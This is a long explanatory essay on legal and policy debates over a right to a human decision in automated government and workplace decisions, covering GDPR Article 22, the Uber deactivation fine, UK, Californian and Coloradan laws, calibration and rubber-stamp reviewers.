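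People could have a right to have someone consider showing them mercy, even if Huq is correct that mercy is discretionary and so nobody can have a right to receive it. Australian job seekers gained something close to this right in 2022. Cancelling 964 people's payments after that was unlawful, even if some of them would have lost the money anyway, because no official had considered whether to spare them.

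The argument is much weaker where legislators have left no discretion, because a merciful reviewer would be breaking the law. Where they have left some discretion, Huq is closer to his opponents than his conclusion suggests. He also thinks machines should not make decisions that require ethical judgement, and whether a penalty suits someone's circumstances is at least partly an ethical question.

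### The price in accuracy

Accuracy is a weak argument for a right to a human decision. Huq concludes that where people and software can do the same task, software will often make fewer errors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the claim that humans catch machines' mistakes will "wear thin" as technology improves. They would still keep human judgement in some areas even if machines produced better outcomes by every measure.

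A right to a human decision could harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, and officials would wrongly refuse 50. Banning the software would wrongly deny benefits to another 30. A reviewer who sees only the software's refusals avoids this problem, because they cannot refuse anyone the software approved. Applicants then get a human judgement without a higher risk of wrongful denial, and other people bear the cost.

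Huq also rejects this narrower guarantee. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq warns that people with false stories would also ask for review, and that reviewers could not easily tell them from the honest ones. He expects wealth and education to influence who asks. A mistaken reversal can give an undeserving person money that a needier one could have had, and in a bail case it can lead to a violent crime.

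He also argues that review adds little where the law lists in advance which facts count, because nothing else a person says can matter. This goes too far, because a person can still dispute those facts. A speed limit allows no excuses, but a driver can still say that the car in the photograph was not hers. Taylor and Noon similarly needed someone to apply the rules to the right facts, not to make an exception.

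The harm done when a reviewer mistakenly reverses a decision is harder to dismiss. A defendant may deserve a hearing, but the state also has a duty to the people a wrongly released defendant might attack. Crootof and colleagues note that protecting one person's dignity sometimes has to be balanced against other serious harms, including harms to someone else's dignity. Supporters of the right can accept this for bail and still insist on a human reviewer for housing or Medicaid, where a mistaken reversal mostly costs money.

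### The reviewer who only confirms

The fourth justification Huq considers concerns society as a whole. Requiring human decisions may slow the use of state power, counter automation bias, limit the power of those who control large amounts of data, and let legal rules develop case by case. Huq accepts that these could be good reasons to use humans in particular places, but he does not think they justify an individual right, because its effects would depend on who happened to invoke it, and audits or other institutions might achieve the same goals better.

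Crootof and colleagues criticize regulators for often adding a human to a decision without saying what that person is meant to do. They identify nine possible functions but take no position on which decisions need a human. The last column below applies these functions to a reviewer who confirms every output without considering the case.

| Function | What the human is there to do | Does a reviewer who only confirms do it? |
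|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix errors, adjust for circumstances or counter bias | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justification | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Only in appearance |
| Dignity | Show respect for the person affected | Only if mere presence is enough |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Takes the blame without having judged |
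| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, a little |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Possibly, by passing on results |

Most of what this reviewer achieves benefits the agency, its regulator or the reviewer, though review may also protect the dignity of the person being decided about. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the dignity argument, in which a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker one, in which the benefit depends on what the human does. A clerk who approves 200 unread refusals in a morning could be showing respect to 200 people only if the strong version is right. It is hard to believe that this shows respect, especially if the refusal letters imply that somebody considered each case.

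The clerk's role does not satisfy the other arguments either, because nobody has heard the applicant or considered mercy. The clerk could one day be an applicant too, but has not judged anyone with that shared vulnerability in mind. Pasquale says it is not enough for people to play "mere functionary roles" in an automated system.

On the rights view, a reviewer who reads every file and agrees with the software each time has given people what the state owes them. A reviewer who approves the same decisions without reading the files has not, even though the outcomes are the same. Someone who counts only errors and costs would call both reviewers a waste of money. A high agreement rate alone therefore cannot show that reviewers are approving decisions without considering them. It would be more useful to know what reviewers read, how long they spend on it and whether they are free to disagree.

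In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the right's aims, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Instead of a general right to a human in the loop, he proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", along with other legal ways to shape and contest automated decisions. Defenders can reply that a right an agency can satisfy with an inattentive clerk was always too weak, and that its failure is a reason to demand a proper hearing. Pasquale's four features would formally require such a hearing, but they would help only if agencies could find enough people with the time and authority to consider each case. Otherwise, an agency could assign the same clerk to conduct the hearing.

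## The case for checking the system instead of each decision

Even a proper hearing before an attentive official helps only people who know how to use it. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) cite a 1965 study of several hundred welfare claimants in which only two of those refused aid knew enough about hearings to use one. Some scholars therefore want to protect people mainly by making agencies measure how often their decisions are wrong and fix the causes. They would spend much of the money needed to review each case on testing the whole system instead.

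### Mashaw's managerial account

Jerry Mashaw, who later criticised the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mathews*, developed this idea in a 1973 report for a federal advisory body and in an article the next year. He had studied agencies that decide huge numbers of benefit claims. He argued that court-style hearings work only for people who are assertive, know the programme's rules and can gather and present evidence, or who can get help from someone like that. Few welfare claimants fitted this description, so he thought hearings and appeals could not make the programme fair.

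In his alternative, as Marcus and colleagues describe it, the agency first sets concrete standards for accuracy, speed and fairness. Its staff then continually re-examine samples of decisions against those standards. When they find a recurring mistake, managers retrain people or move staff and money to where it occurs. This makes the agency responsible for finding errors, which a system of hearings leaves to the claimant.

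Suppose officials in one office misread a form, causing 4% of its refusals. A few of the people affected appeal and win, but the officials go on misreading the form. A quality reviewer who draws 500 refusals at random would find about 20 with the same mistake, and the agency could correct the form for everyone. Software suits this approach especially well because, as Citron pointed out, one repair applies to every later case. Even so, she expects quality control to replace only part of what hearings do.

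### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq rejects a right to a human decision and tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. He says a well-calibrated tool must, at a minimum, not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, but he leaves the details to later work. Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, agrees that agencies owe people better machine decisions, and says this means testing the tools before use and auditing them repeatedly afterwards.

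Statisticians use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose fraud software gives each of 10,000 claims one of three scores. If the software is calibrated, investigators who looked into every claim would find the following.

| Probability of fraud, according to the software | Claims | Claims that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
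| 5% | 8,000 | 400 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 450 |
| 90% | 500 | 450 |

In practice they would check a random sample from each row. If they examined 100 of the claims scored at 90% and found that only 60 were fraudulent, the software's risk scores for that group would be too high.

Even with well-calibrated software, the number of innocent people the agency penalises depends on how high a score it requires before acting. If it acts only on scores of 90%, it penalises 500 people, of whom 50 are innocent. If it also acts on scores of 30%, it penalises 2,000 people, of whom 1,100 are innocent. The software is equally well calibrated in both cases. A right to calibration would therefore protect people only if it came with a rule about how sure the agency must be before it acts.

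The match can also hold overall and fail for a group. Suppose the people scored at 30% are 1,000 workers with steady jobs, 400 of whom committed fraud, and 500 seasonal workers, 50 of whom did. The score is right for the row as a whole but is three times the actual rate for seasonal workers. A program that scored every claim at 13% would be perfectly calibrated, since 1,300 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, but its scores would not separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. Huq's looser definition would exclude some tools like these, but it lets the industry decide what counts as good enough, so a poor program would meet the standard if most vendors sold poor software.

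Huq limits the right to decisions that machines can sensibly make. He excludes cases where the agency lacks good historical data or has nothing measurable to predict. Critics say software that grades teachers has the second problem, because nobody has a sound measure of what a teacher contributes.

Good calibration is harder to enforce than a right to a hearing, because a single claimant can't easily show that a whole system is badly calibrated. Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, concludes that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to fixing design faults, and recommends regulation in advance combined with group lawsuits afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that group suits become easier when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, because all the plaintiffs can point to the same failure, but harder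 when the software treats each person differently. The federal MiDAS case involved a common algorithm but still shrank to four plaintiffs. According to Ho and colleagues, the people accused could not sue as a class because their losses varied too much.

### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues start from the second part of the three-factor test, the risk of error and the value of added safeguards. An agency that has never measured its software's errors knows neither, so it can't weigh them or supply values for *e* and *d* in the break-even formula. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process when the AI affects people's benefits.

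They add an argument from ordinary administrative law, under which courts can strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. An agency that buys software to decide claims and never asks how accurate it is has arguably ignored such a part. Federal purchasing rules also call for agencies to plan tests of major systems they acquire.

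The constitutional argument is more convincing as advice than as a description of the law. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court balanced the interests without a reliable error rate and gave little weight to the figures it had. Ho and colleagues concede that courts hesitate to order agencies to carry out studies, and that no existing law spells out such a duty. They also doubt that judges ask the most useful questions. The federal MiDAS litigation focused on the wording of notices and barely addressed how Michigan could have built a better fraud detector.

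Critics ask why software should have to pass tests that human officials never took. Ho and colleagues accept that this objection has "real force". Missouri's food-aid office had so few staff that applicants could not get the required interview and lost benefits for missing it. A federal court ordered monitoring of the office's performance in 2024, though no algorithm had made the decisions. If testing rules are too demanding, an office like that may keep its old system. Ho and colleagues would therefore require stricter testing where the stakes are higher. Software that only digitises documents might need spot checks, while a program that decides claims would need field experiments and continuous monitoring. They would also let agencies run small pilots with a fallback for the people affected, and measure the accuracy of staff as well as software.

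Their evidence that government can do this comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974. Four years later, a congressional committee asked Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to find out whether the IRS answered its calls, how long callers waited and whether the answers were right. In a small first sample, the IRS answered about 96% of calls, after an average wait of one minute, and 87% of its responses were correct. When staff passed harder questions to a specialist, 79% of the responses were correct.

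The auditors repeated the exercise over the next decade with better questions and samples. The IRS objected to their methods and in 1988 set up its own test-call survey, which the auditors validated the following year. The results showed that wrong answers by staff were a serious problem, so in 1989 the IRS tried out a database to replace paper reference books and an "expert system" that led staff through the questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested that the expert system improved accuracy by 21%. But the auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used it properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had tested it better. The IRS still checks its staff's answers, and reported that about nine in ten answers on tax law were correct in 2023.

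Because the questions and methods changed, the rise from 87% to about 90% is not evidence that testing improved the answers. A more useful lesson comes from the IRS's own trial, where outside auditors found the gap in the design before the government put more money into the software. Test calls are also limited because the caller makes up the question and already knows the right answer. An agency could test eligibility software in a similar way by submitting invented applications, including one from a disabled person whose disability is recorded only in another state database. That might have exposed the fault that led Michigan to refuse Marie Noon, but it would not have shown whether real applicants' records were accurate.

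### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Some defenders of system checks think a guaranteed human reviewer can do harm by making bad software look safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions or give people rights when they face one. Another 14 stress that a human must keep discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

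Green reads the research as showing that people usually cannot do the job these policies give them. If he is right, the policies waste money and also do harm, because the promise of a human check persuades legislators and judges to accept software they would otherwise reject. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but was reassured because judges could disregard them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

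Green also thinks human oversight shifts blame to lower-level staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined two officers, although he had said the program was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use the program.

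He proposes that an agency obtain approval before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, it must justify the plan in writing. He would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency must show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software could do most or all of the work. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. An agency that promises human oversight must also run experiments to show that the oversight works, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the reviewing.

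In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and answer public comments, as they already do with new regulations.

Public approval could also give false comfort. If a council approves a program after reading a favourable report, the agency can cite that vote in its defence when the program fails, much as it can cite a human reviewer. Green's proposal partly addresses this by requiring the agency to keep monitoring the program after approval. It also puts the burden of proof on the agency, which someone weighing harms and benefits might prefer when nobody knows the error rate.

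### A good average and a wrong decision

Suppose an audit shows that 99% of an agency's refusals are correct. If the agency refuses 100,000 people a year, it still wrongly refuses 1,000. If one of them sued under Huq's right, the agency could truthfully reply that its software is well calibrated and meets every industry standard, and she would still be without the benefit. She needs someone who can look at her case and change the outcome.

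Supporters of system checks can answer that no procedure is free of error. Human reviewers also miss some mistakes, and a person whose reviewer misses one is no better off. System checks can also reach people who would never have asked for help. When auditors find a fault, the agency can search its records for everyone affected and reopen their cases, including those of people who threw away the decision letter.

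This reply works for errors with a common cause. It works much less well for a one-off mistake, such as a clerk attaching someone else's medical report to a woman's file. A sample will probably miss that file, and correcting the program would not help her. She should at least have a way to point out the mistake.

### Facts missing from the file

A program can apply every rule correctly to a record that is wrong. *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police arrested Herring because a database still listed a warrant against him that had been withdrawn months earlier. A test that compared the database's answers with its contents would have found no error.

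Auditors can go beyond the file by, for example, telephoning 500 of 100,000 refused applicants to ask about their circumstances and obtain documents. If 20 of them qualify because of something the agency did not know, about 4% of all refusals are probably wrong for the same kind of reason. The agency might respond by adding a question to its form. But the auditors would have found only 20 of the roughly 4,000 people wrongly refused, and to find the rest, someone or something would have to ask every other refused applicant.

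That could be a better form, a program that asks follow-up questions, or an official. Marcus and colleagues want judges to ask more of these questions, especially when one side has no lawyer. They rely on *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a court had jailed a father for not paying child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the state had to provide other safeguards, such as making sure the court learned whether he could afford to pay. The missing fact concerned him alone, but a standard procedure could bring out the same kind of fact in every case. Marcus and colleagues therefore treat Mashaw's management as a supplement to individual hearings.

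### Agencies that test themselves

System checks depend on someone wanting an accurate answer, and an agency may prefer a flattering one. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans refused benefits, ran a quality programme of the sort Mashaw had in mind. According to *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, it picked 5% to 10% of draft decisions at random, and staff attorneys checked them for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

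Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) could compare the checked cases with the rest. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, they found that checking had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They think the design was probably to blame, because meeting the Board's target for "accuracy" worked against correcting errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than in 2017, according to the same researchers in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. GAO has since found shortcomings in how the Board calculates the accuracy rate.

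This is strong evidence against trusting an agency's own accuracy figures. It also weakens the case for individual review, because the programme's lawyers read individual cases before decisions took effect, and the veterans whose cases they read did no better.

Agencies that use software to make decisions have also been reluctant to keep testing it. Wisconsin used a machine-learning program to clear a backlog of unemployment claims, and the official in charge said that it "made no mistakes". Ho and colleagues report that the program's projected weekly error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. State auditors criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests, but it refused to test continuously.

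One answer is to have outsiders do the testing, as the IRS's auditors did, and to give someone the power to withhold money if the results are poor. Courts could add another incentive by deferring to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, as Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests and versions, and a major change to the software could require a new procedure. One audit could then support many decisions, which matters when federal agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". But if judges deferred to audits like the Board's, they would protect the agency's errors, so somebody independent would have to check the audits.

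Individual complaints are another independent check. New York's medical examiner used secret software to interpret mixed DNA samples in criminal cases. After one defendant objected, a federal judge ordered the release of the code, outside experts found serious flaws in it, and the office stopped using the program, as The Volokh Conspiracy recounts. Huq is right that individuals are an erratic safeguard, since that defendant might have pleaded guilty or had a less persistent lawyer. But his objection was outside the office's control, unlike the office's own tests. Ames and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires outside pressure, oversight by the people affected and good internal management.

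### Combining system checks with individual review

Wisconsin's program suggests one way to divide the work between human reviewers and system checks. The program could release a held payment or leave the claim for a person to examine, but it could not refuse anyone. A person therefore decided every claim that might be refused, and the state needed system checks mainly to measure how often the program paid people who did not qualify.

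Where software does issue refusals, system checks can show which kind of review is worth guaranteeing. Suppose that 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 refusals are wrong, 1,500 of them because of a single fault in the code. Once the agency repairs the fault, 98,500 refusals remain, of which 500, or about 0.5%, are wrong. Reviewing every case would then cost more than it saved, because the error rate is far below the 7.7% break-even rate in the first example. Now suppose that 1,500 of the people still refused ask for a review, including 300 of the 500 who were wrongly refused. One in five of those refusals is wrong, which is well above the break-even rate, so review on request would save more than it cost. The other 200 wrongly refused people would have no reviewer, and the agency would learn of them only if it kept sampling its refusals.

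## What current laws guarantee

In the main laws that guarantee a human reviewer, the guarantee depends on how serious the decision is and how large a part software played in it, not on how often the software is wrong. The seriousness of the decision corresponds to the private interest in the three-factor test. Software's share in the decision is a poorer guide to the risk of error, because a program that decides alone may be more accurate than one that advises an overworked official.

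### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person "obtain human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*).

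The article therefore gives two forms of guarantee. By default, a human must take part before the decision is made, whether or not anyone asks. Under the contract and consent exceptions, software may decide alone, and a human reviews the decision only on request. Where a law authorises the decision, legislators choose the safeguards, so a government can largely set the terms for its own benefits software.

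Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain automated decisions. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan because SCHUFA had given them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have made a decision. The lender would not know how the score was calculated and could point to the employee who signed the refusal.

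Under this ruling, software that only recommends can count as making the decision. The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score plainly draws strongly on the score, but a bank that refuses 60 might not.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could then rely on the contract exception more often, so more people would get human review only on request instead of before the decision. In October 2026, Article 22 was still the provision that restricted these decisions, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

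The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but mainly as a feature of the product. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the people overseeing such a system should know its limits, be aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop its output. They generally do not have to review each decision, and Article 14 gives rejected applicants no right to ask them to. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

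### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how they drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers' accounts if it detected signs of fraud or if their ratings were too low, and closed the accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

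In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 Uber drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation under EU rules because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The first penalties concerned parts of the complaint other than automated decisions. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

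In August 2026, six years after the complaint, the Dutch regulator ruled on the deactivations and fined Uber €824,990,000. It found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention", and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. The only larger GDPR fine has been Meta's €1.2 billion penalty, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

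Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection regulator, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber has stopped the practice but appealed the fine. No court had given a final ruling by October 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators.

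In an earlier Dutch case, British and Portuguese drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed them. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal disagreed for most of the drivers, finding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic.

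Someone weighing benefit against cost might treat deactivations for suspected fraud differently from those for low ratings. A platform that waits for a reviewer before suspending a suspected fraudster may lose money, so a short suspension followed by prompt review could be reasonable. Persistently low ratings build up slowly, so someone has plenty of time to review the account before it closes. Article 22 requires a human first in both cases unless one of the exceptions applies.

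### The United Kingdom's new default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including an Article 22 with the same three exceptions, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces. In February 2026 it replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR. The new articles allow most solely automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

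Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The rules apply if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B still largely prohibits these decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. It also forbids them when they rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal basis consisting of a list of pre-approved purposes. For other solely automated decisions with such effects, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

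The Data Protection Act has a parallel set of rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). In these rules, a legal effect counts only if it is "adverse", while the general rules can also cover a decision in someone's favour.

These articles would now allow a platform in Britain to close drivers' accounts automatically, as Uber did, if it used no sensitive data, told the drivers and let them have a human review the decision afterwards. In the EU, the platform would need one of the three exceptions. Article 22C sets no deadline for the human intervention and does not describe what the reviewer must be able to do. Ministers can fill both gaps by regulation under Article 22D, with Parliament's approval. The same article lets them declare that a particular kind of human involvement is, or is not, meaningful, so they could strengthen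 the guarantee or deprive it of any real effect.

### California and Colorado

California's Senate Bill 947 requires human review before some decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, even if the employee doesn't ask. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

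The Act does not define "primarily". In an enforcement case, however, once someone has shown that software played a part, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps enforcement because the employer has the records. The Act also mentions "deactivation", the word platforms use for closing a driver's account, but only in the provision on the burden of proof. The duties concern the discipline and dismissal of an "employee", so platforms may argue that the duties do not apply to drivers who work as contractors.

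Enforcement could be weak. A law professor quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) says that workers cannot sue and that only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs $100, an employer facing only this penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever it expected to be caught less than one time in five. Courts can also order punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier.

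Colorado covers far more decisions, but people get a review only if they ask for one. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 (Tech Times, *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, 2026), and xAI challenged it in court. A federal judge suspended enforcement in April 2026 (National Law Review). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

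The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. If software "materially influenced" an adverse decision in one of these areas, the organisation has 30 days to explain the software's role and the person's rights. It must also offer "meaningful human review" if the person asks, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Software meets the "materially influenced" test if it was more than a trivial factor and affected the result, even if a human made the final choice.

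That last phrase allows some weighing of losses, but the Act does not specify whose losses count. A lender might regard a $100 review as unreasonable because the loan would have earned it only $80, even if the applicant lost a home because of the refusal. The state's attorney general must issue rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, and could use them to settle whose losses count.

Colorado's Act excludes activities relating to technologies used to prevent fraud, so an agency with software like MiDAS could argue that it owed no review under this law. The Act also exempts most decisions by organisations that federal health privacy law covers, including state Medicaid programmes, so a refusal like Marie Noon's might fall outside it even though public benefits are on its list. In both cases people would still have their constitutional right to due process and whatever appeals the programme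 offers.

### A judge as the guaranteed human

In criminal courts a human already makes the decision, so the law has to control how software influences that person. *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS risk scores, bars judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must explain what other factors support the sentence. Each report with a score must carry written warnings, including that the vendor keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

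A sentencing judge has more power and independence than any other reviewer discussed here, but the court provided no way to tell whether a judge has set the score aside. A judge who reads "high risk" and then lists the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime has met the requirement, even if the score led to an extra year in prison.

The table compares what each rule requires.

| Rule | Trigger | When a human looks | Must the person ask? | What the human must be able to do |
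|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, default | Solely automated decision with a legal or similar effect | Before the decision | No | Not defined in the article |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | The same | On request | Yes | Intervene; no details |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | The same | On request | Yes | Intervene; ministers may add details |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Before the decision | No | Corroborate the output or stop its use |
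| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | After the decision | Yes | Approve, change or override it |
| *State v. Loomis* | Risk score at sentencing | Before the sentence | No | Choose the sentence and give independent reasons |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk system | While the system is in use | No right to ask | Disregard, override or stop the output |

### The incentive to add a nominal human

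*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that human review has two roles in data protection law. It is one of the safeguards an organisation must provide for automated decisions, and it also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. An organisation can therefore avoid the duty to provide a reviewer by involving a person earlier in the process, and it has a financial reason to choose the cheapest person whose involvement would count.

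An agency that makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year would pay £500,000 for reviews if 5% of people asked for one and each review cost £100. It could instead pay a clerk £24 an hour to approve every decision in 30 seconds, which would cost £20,000. If the clerk's approval legally counts as human involvement, the agency saves £480,000, and the 5,000 people who would have asked for a review lose the right to human intervention that data protection law would have given them if the software had openly decided alone.

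The researcher Ben Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", according to SmarterArticles. SmarterArticles' main example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that dismissed about 300 of its roughly 2,500 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year. Amazon's lawyer had written that the system generated dismissals "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system, which is compatible with the lawyer's statement if they seldom did so.

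To stop organisations from doing this, regulators have defined meaningful involvement. European regulators' guidelines from 2018 require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, is more detailed. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This review should happen in every case, before the decision applies to the person. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. The clerk who spends 30 seconds on each file would almost certainly fail this test.

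The guidance also has weak points. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a human resources manager reviews data from an automatic clock and then warns an employee about lateness. The example does not require the manager to ask why the employee was late, or whether the clock was right. The ICO also thinks that a system makes no decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It does count refusals of benefits as significant, but an agency might argue that its software merely applies an income limit set by Parliament. That would be a bad reason to withhold a reviewer, because software can apply a rule wrongly, as Michigan's did when it used the wrong income formula for Noon.

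The ICO may still change these criteria. In November 2026, its *AdTech 3.0* described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Thirty employers is a small group, but if the finding is typical, many rejected applicants have a right to a human reviewer that nobody has told them about.

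The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in September 2026. It concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", in a passage quoted by Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and time to act on that view.

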